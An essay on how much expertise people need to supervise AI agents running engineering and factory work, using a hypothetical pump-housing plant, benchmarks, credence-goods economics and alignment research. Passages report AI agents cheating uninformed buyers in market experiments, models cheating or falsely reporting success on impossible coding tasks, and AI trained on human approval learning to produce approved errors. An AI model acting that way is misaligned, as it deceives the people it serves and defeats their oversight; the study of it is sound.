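# How much expertise people need to supervise AI that manages engineering and production work

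## What it means to supervise an AI that manages technical work

Supervising an AI that manages technical work means being accountable for engineering or production work that the AI plans, carries out, or both. The work may be a computer program, a factory schedule, a furnace setting or the design of a part. The supervisor is the one person accountable for giving the job to the AI, for defining it, and for the consequences of a failure, such as a cracked part.

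Managers have long been responsible for work they could not do themselves. Firms that buy complex engineering from contractors, for example, try to be an "intelligent customer", able to specify, supervise and accept the contractors' work. AI makes supervision harder because it often has more knowledge of the work than the supervisor, and can produce finished-looking results faster than the supervisor can read them. How much does the supervisor still need to know about the work?

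The AI systems that manage technical work are agents, which Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, distinguishes from tools. A tool, such as a code-completion program, helps a person carry out a task. An agent takes a goal, plans the steps, acts on them (often by calling on other tools and agents) and returns a result for review. Alenezi borrows a model from human-factors research that divides any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A smoke alarm automates the first stage and leaves the rest to people. Agents heavily automate all four at once, and the model predicts that this arrangement places the greatest burden on the supervisor. One plausible reason is that people no longer handle the work between stages, so nobody looks at it unless someone has arranged for that to happen.

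### What agents do in late 2026

Agents have advanced furthest in software. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how one developer, Jarred Sumner, used agents to move Bun, a widely used programming toolkit, from the language Zig to Rust. The agents produced about a million lines of code in under two weeks, for around $165,000. Anthropic estimates that a project that size would previously have cost $3 to $4 million over four years.

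Sumner did most of his own work at the start. He and Claude worked out a rulebook for translating each ambiguous construction, and he assigned eight agents to look for eight kinds of failure he expected from experience. Then he ran a trial on three files. One agent translated them by the rulebook, another translated them as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third compared the two versions and wrote new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files. In the full run, when the reviewing agents kept finding the same mistake, the remedy was to change the rule and regenerate the affected files rather than patch the code by hand. The finished program passed all of Bun's existing tests. Nineteen faults surfaced after the new code went in, and Anthropic reports that all have since been fixed.

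This is a vendor's account of its own product, but Sumner's expertise is the bigger caveat here. He co-founded Bun and wrote the original in Zig. The case is good evidence of what an expert can direct agents to do, but it doesn't show what a newcomer to Bun would have achieved with the same agents.

Models have since become more capable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch in testing before the November release.

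In factories the clearest example comes from the chip company NVIDIA. Its Factory Operations Blueprint is a reference design from which developers build a "factory manager agent" on top of a plant's existing data and machines. NVIDIA (2026) illustrates it with a line that assembles circuit boards:

1. An optical inspection machine raises an alert about a board.
2. The manager agent has an inspection agent take a second look.
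3. A fleet agent sends a robot to carry the board to the rework station.
4. A root-cause agent searches the machine data for what went wrong and writes a report with its evidence and a recommended correction.

The developers who install the system choose which of these decisions wait for an operator's review. Planning works similarly. A Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, makes more than a thousand products a year. When a rush order arrives, agents simulate its effect on costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-ups, so a planner does not have to query each system in turn.

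The savings figures are less reliable than the description of the system. NVIDIA claims cost savings of "up to 20%" from the planning system, but the blueprint is still in early access. When NVIDIA first announced it, in June 2026, most of the gains were projections by the first users. Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, projected an 80% improvement in the time it takes to find root causes. NVIDIA also wrote that another manufacturer, Advantech, had deployed an energy-managing agent in its own factories, but IT Brief UK described Advantech's agents as pilot projects and the 10% energy saving as something expected on full deployment. The blueprint therefore shows what manufacturers are building but is weak evidence of how well it works. Testing is now a subject in its own right, and CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports on a forum about the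 reliability of industrial agents, held at a Beijing conference in early December.

### How much of the work is acceptable

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work would satisfy a paying client (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the version a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work.

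In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8% by mid-2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of its nearest rivals in the same table. Better models account for only part of the rise, because by mid-2026 the testers were also giving each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than thirty professional applications, and a second AI that criticised its drafts.

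Nobody would give an agent the job if only 2.5% of its results were acceptable, and if nearly all were, an occasional spot check might be enough. At rates in between, such as 41%, the agent's value depends on whether someone can tell which results are acceptable.

Checking an AI's technical work seems to be getting harder. A non-expert could have spotted many of the failures that Mazeika and colleagues catalogued in 2025. Of the results, 17.6% had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, like the eight-second video for a client who had ordered eight minutes. In a bathroom design from mid-2026, one agent's picture of the finished room looked good, but the agent had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. Somebody had to open the model to find out. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge in place of people, the judge gave the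 two newest models it assessed between two and three times their true score. The Center attributes this to the judge being poor at operating the professional software that a proper inspection requires.

The human judges could also compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version of the same job, which supervisors can rarely do. The index leaves out physical work, projects that need conversation with the client, and teamwork such as project management, so it measures how agents perform as freelancers and provides little evidence about how they would manage a plant. In the index, the agents' success rate did not fall as the human working time rose, so the fact that a person could do a job in an hour is a poor reason to expect an agent to get it right.

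### Four levels of handing over

A plant or a software team can give an agent more or less of the work. Four levels cover most arrangements.

| Level | Who plans | Who acts | Where the person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Person, with suggestions from the AI | Person | At every decision |
| Execution | Person | AI | Before the work, by writing the plan |
| Approval | AI | AI, once a person agrees | Between plan and action |
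| Management | AI | AI | Afterwards, on reading what happened |

One system can work at several levels at once. In NVIDIA's circuit-board example, the correction recommended in the root-cause report counts as advice. The robot's trip to the rework station counts as management if the developers allow it without review, and as approval if an operator must agree to it.

Software teams already work near the management level. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes Devin, a programming agent from the company Cognition, which can monitor a live service and start investigating a sudden spike without being asked. Cognition expects that within a year or two, 90% of sessions will begin with the agent finding the problem itself. Claude agents went further in mathematics, working largely on their own for eleven days to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic,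 the people involved wrote a one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. But a program can check every step of such a proof, and there is no equivalent check for running a furnace.

The level determines when a person can step in, but whether that helps depends on what the person knows. A manager who approves plans she cannot judge is in practice at the management level, and her approval only adds a delay.

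### The supervisor's tasks

Whatever the level, the supervisor's work falls into six tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Decide which parts of the work to hand over, and at which level.
2. Specify what the work must achieve, within which limits and to which standards. The written result is the specification.
3. Direct the agent as it works: answer its questions, set priorities, correct its course.
4. Watch the work closely enough to notice trouble in time, in spite of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says in place of one's own search for evidence.
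5. Accept the finished work, or refuse it. Acceptance is the decision that the work meets its specification and may go into use.
6. Take over when the agent fails, which means stopping it, making things safe and getting the work done some other way.

The six tasks do not take equal effort. In the Bun project, specification took the most human time because it included the rulebook and its trial run. Acceptance took little effort because Bun already had a large set of tests, though those tests missed nineteen faults. The tasks also depend on each other, since people are unlikely to check at acceptance for a requirement that was missing from the specification.

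### Kinds of expertise

People who say that a supervisor "needs expertise" may mean any of three things. Domain expertise is knowledge of the work, such as metallurgy, process control or accounting rules. Skill with AI tools is knowing how to divide a job among agents, what information to give them and where they tend to go wrong. General management skill covers budgets, priorities, deadlines and people. Someone can have a lot of one and none of another, and training in AI tools does not provide domain expertise.

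Domain expertise also comes in degrees. A supervisor with working knowledge can state requirements and recognise common errors without being able to do the work expertly. A study that Alenezi reports suggests that learning the vocabulary does not get a person most of the way to that level. The researchers took failed requests for computer code that beginning students had written and replaced the informal wording with the correct technical terms. Most of the requests still failed. Success depended on how much information the request contained about the inputs, outputs, unusual cases and constraints. These were novices on programming exercises, so the result may not carry over fully to a foundry, but the mechanism probably does. A person who does not know that cooling speed affects steel will leave cooling speed out of the request, even if the terminology is correct.

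Expertise in this sense is specific to a task, not a job title. Sumner is an expert on translating Bun but presumably not on heat treatment. An engineer who designs castings may never have run a furnace. Whether someone is qualified to supervise an AI therefore depends on which decision she is supervising.

### An invented example: the pump-housing plant

A hypothetical plant makes cast-steel housings for industrial pumps, the outer shells that hold the liquid under pressure. Workers cast, heat-treat, machine and test each housing. An AI agent schedules orders across the foundry, the furnaces and the machine tools. It also sets the heat-treatment temperatures, holding times and cooling rates that give the steel its final strength and toughness, and it proposes design changes, such as a thinner wall to save metal.

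The operations manager is responsible for all of the AI's work. She uses AI tools every day and writes clear instructions. She is an expert in scheduling, with fifteen years of experience planning production, and can see at a glance when a schedule leaves no time for furnace maintenance. She has some working knowledge of design because she knows what customers send back. She is a beginner in heat treatment because she has no training in metallurgy.

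Now suppose the agent suggests leaving the housings to cool slowly inside the furnace after tempering, the reheating step that makes hardened steel less brittle. Fewer housings warp, and the slow cooling fits into the night shift. She can measure both improvements. But some alloy steels lose toughness when they cool slowly from tempering, while their hardness barely changes, so the plant's routine hardness test would still give a good reading on a housing that might crack under a sudden load. An impact test, in which a pendulum breaks a notched sample of the steel, would detect the loss, but she would have to know to ask for one.

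## Deciding what a non-expert can safely hand over

The operations manager at the pump-housing plant would probably let the agent choose the cooling rate, since nothing about the choice looks risky to her. Deciding what to hand over is difficult because she needs some knowledge of the work to see which parts of it she cannot supervise. AI safety researchers have argued about this problem for years, and economists have studied a version of it involving car mechanics since the 1970s.

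### The client who cannot judge the work

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) is a pessimistic reply to people who hope to hand AI the alignment problem, which is getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. John Wentworth, who works on alignment, expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck whenever people outsource thinking they could not do themselves.

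Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that the job is possible in principle. Such a client makes incoherent requests and misunderstands the answers. In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer. Neither of them notices that text produced this way doesn't depend on whether the plan is good.

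Hiring a better expert doesn't solve this, because the client can't recognise one. Wentworth takes this point from *Great Hackers*, an essay about programmers in which Paul Graham calls it the design paradox. A company without taste can't make its products beautiful by hiring a great designer, because it can't tell who is great. Portfolios don't help someone who can't see which designs are good, and Graham thinks awards mostly follow fashion and connections. A client using AI has to choose a model, a way of prompting it and which answers to reward, and she needs the same judgement to choose well.

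The client may also not notice that anything has gone wrong. People fix most bad work by seeing what failed and trying again, but repeated attempts won't help a client who doesn't see the failure.

In a factory, incoherent requests are probably the smallest worry. If the manager asks for a lighter housing with the same shape and the same steel, an agent can work out that this is impossible and tell her. Incomplete requests are more dangerous because nothing about them looks wrong. "Reduce warping" is a reasonable instruction, and slow cooling satisfies it even if it harms the steel in a way she didn't think to rule out. She can also misunderstand a true report, as when the agent says that hardness is within limits and she takes this to mean that the steel is sound. And she would struggle to spot an impostor, because the agent writes in the same confident style about scheduling, where it may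 be excellent, and metallurgy, where it may not be.

The big difference between engineering and alignment research is that failures go unnoticed less often in engineering. When Wentworth wrote, nobody had a significantly smarter-than-human AI on which to test alignment ideas, whereas a late order annoys a customer within a week. In much of engineering, failures show up about that quickly. Where they don't, his argument applies almost unchanged.

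Wentworth considers better interfaces as a remedy. He tells a story about a bomber, possibly the B-52, whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. A small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever fixed the problem. But someone who understood the domain had to know which mistake to prevent, so a good interface shifts the need for expertise to its designer. Wentworth prefers that the client learn some of the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to make her noticeably more likely to catch errors. Only experiments on people who direct AI outside their own field can test that prediction.

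### When checking is easier than doing

Several readers thought the argument proved too much. One pointed out that Tim Cook could not have designed the iPhone by himself and the head of Boeing could not design a modern airliner, yet the phones and the planes work. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post stated the general principle that validating an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer added, someone who had solved alignment would be no more persuasive than someone who hadn't.

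In the discussion, Wentworth replied that when outsourcing succeeds, it is often because the client could have done the work herself, is buying a fairly standard product, or has hired an expert whom other experts keep an eye on, as doctors do with each other. He gave the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to build an app to keep track of customers. The app was slow and buggy. Another reader objected that people can see those faults without knowing how to program. That is true, and the uncle did see them, but he couldn't tell which developer would have done better, and he couldn't afford to keep buying apps until he found out.

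In the plant example, the readers' reply works well once someone has chosen the right check, but it does little for a supervisor who has to choose it herself. An impact test on a steel sample is quick, and a technician who knows no metallurgy can read the result, so checking the steel is much easier than understanding why it becomes brittle. But somebody has to know that toughness is the property to check. Mathematical results about checking being easier than solving assume that someone has already stated the problem exactly, and an ignorant client hasn't done that.

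One commenter proposed three conditions under which a non-expert can outsource a difficult project:

1. A non-expert can easily verify the result.
2. The client can offer a believable reward for it.
3. Somebody is able to achieve it.

A larger project also qualifies if the client can divide it into parts that she can verify and pay for separately. The commenter's main example is that John F. Kennedy could have promised $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the moon. He didn't need to know how to build a rocket, because anyone could see whether the astronauts had arrived and come home. Louis XV of France could have offered money and honours for a smallpox vaccine, but he had no standard way to tell an effective medicine from a useless one. A modern government can buy vaccines because clinical trials now exist. Its officials don't need to know how to run a trial,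 but they depend on people who do.

Even in the moon case, a non-expert can verify less than it seems. A safe return proves that one flight succeeded, but gives little information about how close that flight came to disaster. The Space Shuttle flew 24 missions before Challenger broke up in 1986, and each of them looked to a layperson like evidence that the design was safe.

Dividing the work adds a risk, because changes that pass separate checks can cause a failure together. A housing might tolerate either a thinner wall or slightly brittle steel, but not both. If the agent proposes the two changes a month apart, each could pass its own check, and the plant would then ship housings that crack. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have to understand both changes, because the two check results don't show it.

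An AI agent doesn't need a bounty to take the job, but developers train agents by rewarding results, and a plant can pay a vendor by results. In both cases the reward depends on what someone measures. Paying the vendor for fewer warped housings gives it a reason to recommend slow cooling.

### What economists learned from car repairs

Economists call products like the manager's heat treatment credence goods, because the buyer can't fully judge their quality even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added this category to search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, which she can judge only by trying them. Emons, in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work as well as they would have if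 the old ones had been faulty, so the driver never learns that she wasted her money.

In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish three ways a seller can exploit a buyer who knows less. Undertreatment is selling a cheap repair that doesn't solve the problem, overtreatment is selling an expensive repair when a cheap one would do, and overcharging is billing for work the seller never did. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if knowledge protects the buyer.

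Two rules might protect a non-expert buyer. Liability requires the seller to solve the buyer's problem. Verifiability lets the buyer see which treatment she received, so the seller can't bill for a different one. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested both rules in a laboratory market with 936 participants. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. Half the time she had a big problem, which only a treatment costing the seller 6 points could solve. Otherwise she had a small problem, which a treatment costing 2 points could also solve. Only the seller knew which problem she had.

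The cheap treatment works half the time, so if the buyer expects to get it every time, she can expect to earn 5 − *p* on average at price *p*. If the seller has to solve the problem, she earns 10 − *p*. She earns 1.6 by staying out of the market, so without that obligation on the seller she should refuse any price above 3.4, which doesn't cover the seller's cost of providing the expensive treatment.

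In theory, either rule should have made the market fully efficient. With verifiability, sellers could have shown buyers that they had no incentive to choose the wrong treatment by setting prices that earned the same profit on both, but only about 4% of their price offers did this. The results below are for the basic market, where each buyer faced a single seller and could not identify sellers she had met before.

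| Rule | Share of possible gains achieved | Big problems that got the cheap treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability only | 16% | 60% |
| Liability only | 84% | None (the rule forbids it) |
| Both | 81% | None (the rule forbids it) |

Without liability, buyers earned less on average than they would have by staying out of the market. Letting them recognise sellers from earlier rounds made little difference to efficiency. Even in the market with neither rule, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

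For a plant that runs an agent, the closest thing to verifiability is a complete log of what the agent did. The manager can learn from the log that the housings cooled in the furnace for nine hours, but not whether they should have. The experiment suggests that such records do little for people who can't judge what the job required. Liability, such as a contract that makes the vendor pay for cracked housings, looks more promising. But the buyers in the experiment found out immediately whether their problem was solved, whereas a housing might crack after eight years. By then the plant would have sold thousands more, and the payment wouldn't undo an injury.

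*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) examines whether AI sellers exploit ignorant buyers in the same kind of market. Its agents ran on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. In single-round markets with neither rule, sellers without a stated objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Instructing them to care about fairness or the total payoff removed most of the cheating. AI buyers offered little protection because they looked at prices and ignored the sellers' incentives. In one repeated version, they kept buying and earned about half of what they would have earned by staying out. Erlei and Meub told the agents to find a strategy for the game, so this is weak evidence that a factory agent would cheat, but it does suggest that a buyer should not assume honesty by default.

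Disclosing the AI's objective may help. In Erlei (2025), *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, human sellers could delegate their choices to an AI and choose its objective. When buyers could see that objective, sellers whose AI served both sides won customers from sellers whose AI served only the seller. Disclosure helps against bad intentions, but at the pump-housing plant the objective is already visible, and the problem is that "less warping" leaves out toughness.

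### Work without a clear test

The market experiments have a right answer that the buyer can't see, but some work has no agreed test at all. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, a clear measurement shows how good the result is. In normal science, researchers have to interpret their results, but they can keep correcting their conclusions with experiments and mathematics, and he thinks people have judged such work fairly well. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker.

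Most engineering falls under the first two headings, which makes it easier to supervise. Furnace throughput can be measured as a number. Finding out why a batch cracked is normal science, because an engineer can test each suspected cause. Deciding how much safety margin to leave for conditions no pump has yet run in is closer to conceptual research, at least until someone tests a housing under those conditions.

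Carlsmith also separates judging the output from judging how it was produced. A manager who can't assess a metallurgist's report can still ask where he trained, whether his past advice held up and whether he is trying to do good work. Carlsmith notes that evidence of honest effort is harder to get for an AI. Its past record is available, but a record in scheduling is poor evidence of how well it will advise on heat treatment. Carlsmith also doubts that dividing up the work can replace knowledge entirely. His example is a huge team of ordinary online workers, who he doubts could judge new research in string theory even if someone split the task into small pieces and AIs argued over it in front of them.

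*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed account of work that is hard to supervise. It calls a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria. Fuzziness alone is harmless, since everyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because training an AI on human approval then teaches it to produce errors that people approve of.

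They give other reasons a reviewer might miss an AI's errors more often than a person's. An AI can make mistakes no human colleague would, so nobody looks for them. It produces more work than reviewers can read carefully. Its errors also tend to repeat across outputs, so ten reports that agree may all depend on one mistaken assumption. At the plant, an agent could easily write separate reports on strength, fatigue and service life that all assume the same wrong toughness value, and their agreement would then be no evidence that they are correct.

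Bowkis and colleagues' main conclusion is about AI far more capable than people, and they argue for it without running an experiment. But they also cite developers' tests of spring 2026 models on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but supervisors with little domain expertise are the most likely to set one by accident.

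They argue that in most fields repeated attempts eventually expose mistakes, but in alignment the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe. Their colleague Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it most directly, but the patient may die. A test in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a body. Engineers face the same trade-off when they choose between running a housing in a refinery until it bursts and measuring a sample in the laboratory.

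Engineering is usually better off than alignment here, because the industry can survive a burst housing and learn from it. Engineers learned much of what they know about brittle steel from things that broke. A metallurgist already knows those lessons, but the operations manager doesn't, so she would have to learn them from new failures. For research purposes, Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that an expert can supervise easily and a non-expert can't. If such tasks exist, how hard a task is to supervise depends partly on who supervises it, so a plant can change either the task or the supervisor.

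### Sorting the work by when a fault would show

All of these arguments depend on whether and when the supervisor finds out that something is wrong, so a practical way to sort engineering work is by how soon a layperson would notice a fault. She would notice some faults at once or within days. Others, such as fatigue (cracks that grow under repeated loads) and corrosion, take years to appear. A reduced safety margin may never show in any single product, only in the failure rate across thousands. Here are six decisions the plant's agent might make.

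| Decision | How a layperson would learn of a fault | When | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which housings go through the furnaces | Shipments leave late | At once | The agent, with the manager watching |
| Moving bolt holes to suit a new pump cover | The cover doesn't fit | At once | The agent, after a trial fit on one housing |
| Slow cooling after tempering | A housing cracks under a sudden load | Perhaps after years | A metallurgist, who also chooses the test |
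| Cheaper stainless steel for seawater pumps | Corrosion eats into the wall | After years | A corrosion specialist |
| Thinner wall | More housings crack across the whole fleet | Only in statistics | A design engineer, who sets a minimum thickness |
| X-raying one casting in twenty instead of every one | More flawed castings reach customers | Only in statistics | A quality engineer, who sets the sampling rate |

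The decision whether to X-ray fewer castings is easy to get wrong because it would reach the manager as a scheduling proposal. Inspection is holding up production, and checking fewer castings would clear the queue. Scheduling is her speciality, so a plant that divided decisions by department would leave this one to her, even though she can't judge the effect on the castings.

Experience won't help her judge the thinner wall. Suppose the change raises the share of housings that crack within ten years from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If she follows 500 thin-walled housings for the full ten years, the chance that none of them cracks is 0.999^500, or about 61%, compared with 95% for the old wall. So she will probably see no cracks whether or not the agent has made the product ten times more likely to crack. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, she would need about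 3,000 housings to last ten years without cracking.

Decisions that could cause serious or irreversible harm need limits set by an expert, even when the harm would be visible at once, as with a furnace explosion. If a mistake would cause only an ordinary fault that shows early, the manager can let the agent try things and correct it as she goes.

A good test can also move a decision up the table. An impact test reveals in minutes brittleness that might take years to show up in service, and once a metallurgist has chosen the test and the passing score, the manager can apply both without her. The plant then needs the metallurgist once for each kind of decision, which costs far less than having her approve every batch. She has to review the test and passing score again if her assumptions no longer hold, for example because the agent has switched to another alloy or a much thicker casting.

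The manager can't sort all of these decisions alone. She could ask of each one, "If this were wrong, what would I see, and when?", and not hand over any decision for which she has no answer. That would catch some of the hidden faults, but not slow cooling, which she would wrongly expect to show up as warped housings or a bad hardness reading. So people who know metallurgy and design should go through the list with her before the agent starts work, and again when it begins to make a new kind of decision.

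## How far people get when they direct AI outside their own field

Wentworth expected that even partial knowledge of a subject would make a client noticeably more likely to catch an AI's errors. If he was right, the operations manager at the pump-housing plant could become much better at supervising heat treatment long before she knew as much as a metallurgist. Researchers have since collected a fair amount of evidence on this, though nearly all of it comes from programming and office work.

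### Four hundred thousand programming sessions

The largest data set is in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, so most of these people were directing it rather than doing it.

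For privacy reasons, a Claude model rather than a researcher read the transcripts. It rated how much each person seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they worded their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they or Claude did more of the correcting. The rating applies to the task, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case the script mishandles at month-end.

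The model also judged whether people achieved what they set out to do. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" only if it also had at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, code committed to the project, or the user confirming that the result was right. The analysis left out sessions with no clear goal. It compared sessions of the same kind, subject, month and estimated value, and separated people in software jobs from everyone else.

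| Outcome | Novices | People with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone but novices) |

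Expertise seems to matter most when a session runs into trouble, meaning errors, failed tests, repeated attempts at the same thing, or a frustrated user. Experts reached verified success about twice as often as novices overall, but almost four times as often in troubled sessions. Experts also got into trouble less often, and their troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as novices', which suggests the problems were harder. Harder problems should lower the experts' recovery rate, so the comparison may understate their advantage.

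A person's occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. The success rates of the ten largest occupations were all within seven percentage points of the software group's, and managers did slightly better than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may have transferable skills, or may be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for, which the model counts as evidence of success.

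This finding mostly isn't about people who direct AI outside their own field. A lawyer who has Claude write a script that flags missing clauses in contracts may not be a programmer, but she is the right person to judge whether the script found them. Similarly, the operations manager could probably have an agent build her a scheduling program without knowing how to code. But if she had it work on a furnace recipe, she would be a novice in the sense that Anthropic measured.

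### Why most of the gain comes early

Verified success roughly doubled from novice to intermediate and rose by at most five points from intermediate to expert. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the domain is enough to get most of the benefit.

This may be because Claude already supplies most of the knowledge about how to do the work, which makes some of an expert's knowledge redundant. But Claude can't supply the facts of the person's situation, such as which result she needs and which exceptions matter. Someone with working knowledge can usually state these facts and tell when the answer is badly off. A novice often can't do either. She also has little idea what to try next when the first attempt fails, which would explain why so many novices gave up.

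However, the measure may also overstate how well people with intermediate expertise do. The model rated success against the person's own goal, and an expert probably sets a harder goal and is stricter about the result. An expert also anticipates problems that rarely come up within a session, such as an unusual load or two changes that are safe separately but dangerous together. A transcript that ends when the tests pass wouldn't show the value of that. Experts did work differently from everyone else. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices.

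The steep rise at the bottom of the scale is better evidence than the flat stretch at the top. The study supports teaching the manager some metallurgy, but it doesn't show that this would qualify her to approve a new heat treatment.

### Problems with the measurements

The same kind of model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A person tends to look competent when a session goes smoothly, whatever she knows. Asking Claude to verify its work could also raise a person's expertise rating, and passing tests count as concrete evidence of success, so someone who has only learned to type "run the tests" might score higher on both.

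The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from this. The gap is smaller but still considerable (77% against 91–92%) on the looser measure, which doesn't require a hard sign. The figure for giving up is a little more reliable because it depends partly on a count of lines of code. The effect is probably real, but it could be well below a doubling.

A program can also pass its tests and still have defects, as the nineteen faults in Bun showed. A user's satisfaction is even weaker evidence than passing tests, especially if the user is a novice. Anthropic did not see what happened after the sessions, so nobody knows how much of the code people went on to use. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if people who can't program believe they can succeed with it.

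A small experiment shows what a measure like this can miss. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals the same agent and half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. A large American company had used this assignment to hire data scientists. The data didn't include who had left, and participants could read this in the instructions.

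Without guidance, the agent makes up a rule for who counts as a leaver, such as anyone whose meeting hours drop, and then predicts the leavers from the same meeting hours. The model scores above 90% because it has learned the agent's rule, but its predictions provide no information about who will leave. Fifteen of the 20 participants handed in a trained model, and 11 of those models had this fault.

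People who delegated more finished more of the assignment, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the assumptions, and they finished less. People who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work was no better. Ma and colleagues studied only twenty people, chose a task that the agent was known to get wrong, and present their results as hypotheses to test. Still, a faulty notebook in this experiment could contain code that ran, get an impressive score and satisfy its owner, so Anthropic's method might well have counted it as a verified success.

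### Writing articles at a trading company

Anthropic observed people doing tasks they had chosen themselves. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) instead gave people with different backgrounds the same task, in an experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company. Seventy-eight employees each planned and then wrote an article for the company's website. Twelve were web analysts who write such articles as part of their job, 26 were marketing specialists, who do related work, and 40 were technology specialists such as software developers. The researchers randomly chose some members of each group to receive an AI tool.

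Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average grades, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, all the groups planned about equally well, and better than the web analysts did without it. AI also helped the marketing specialists write articles as well as the analysts, but the technology specialists still did not. The technology specialists scored 3.42 for writing without AI, so AI did not improve the quality of their articles. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives 3.42 as their score with AI, a discrepancy that makes no practical difference, and puts them about 13% behind the other groups.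 Across all the groups, writing took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 without it.

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) explains that the technology specialists went wrong by editing the AI's drafts as if they were technical documentation. They made the articles too short for search engines, cut the passages that invite readers to act, and removed marketing language whose purpose they didn't recognise. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make his article sound more like marketing. Others pasted in what the AI had written. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told Charter, a publication about work, that people in a field they don't understand perform "at the baseline of the model" and can catch only blatant errors. Some of the editors probably did worse than that by changing the AI's draft.

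The experiment is too small to show that the marketing specialists did as well as the experts. If the researchers split the twelve analysts evenly, only six wrote with AI, and a moderate difference between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed. The tool also dates from 2024, and a current model might write an article that needs no editing.

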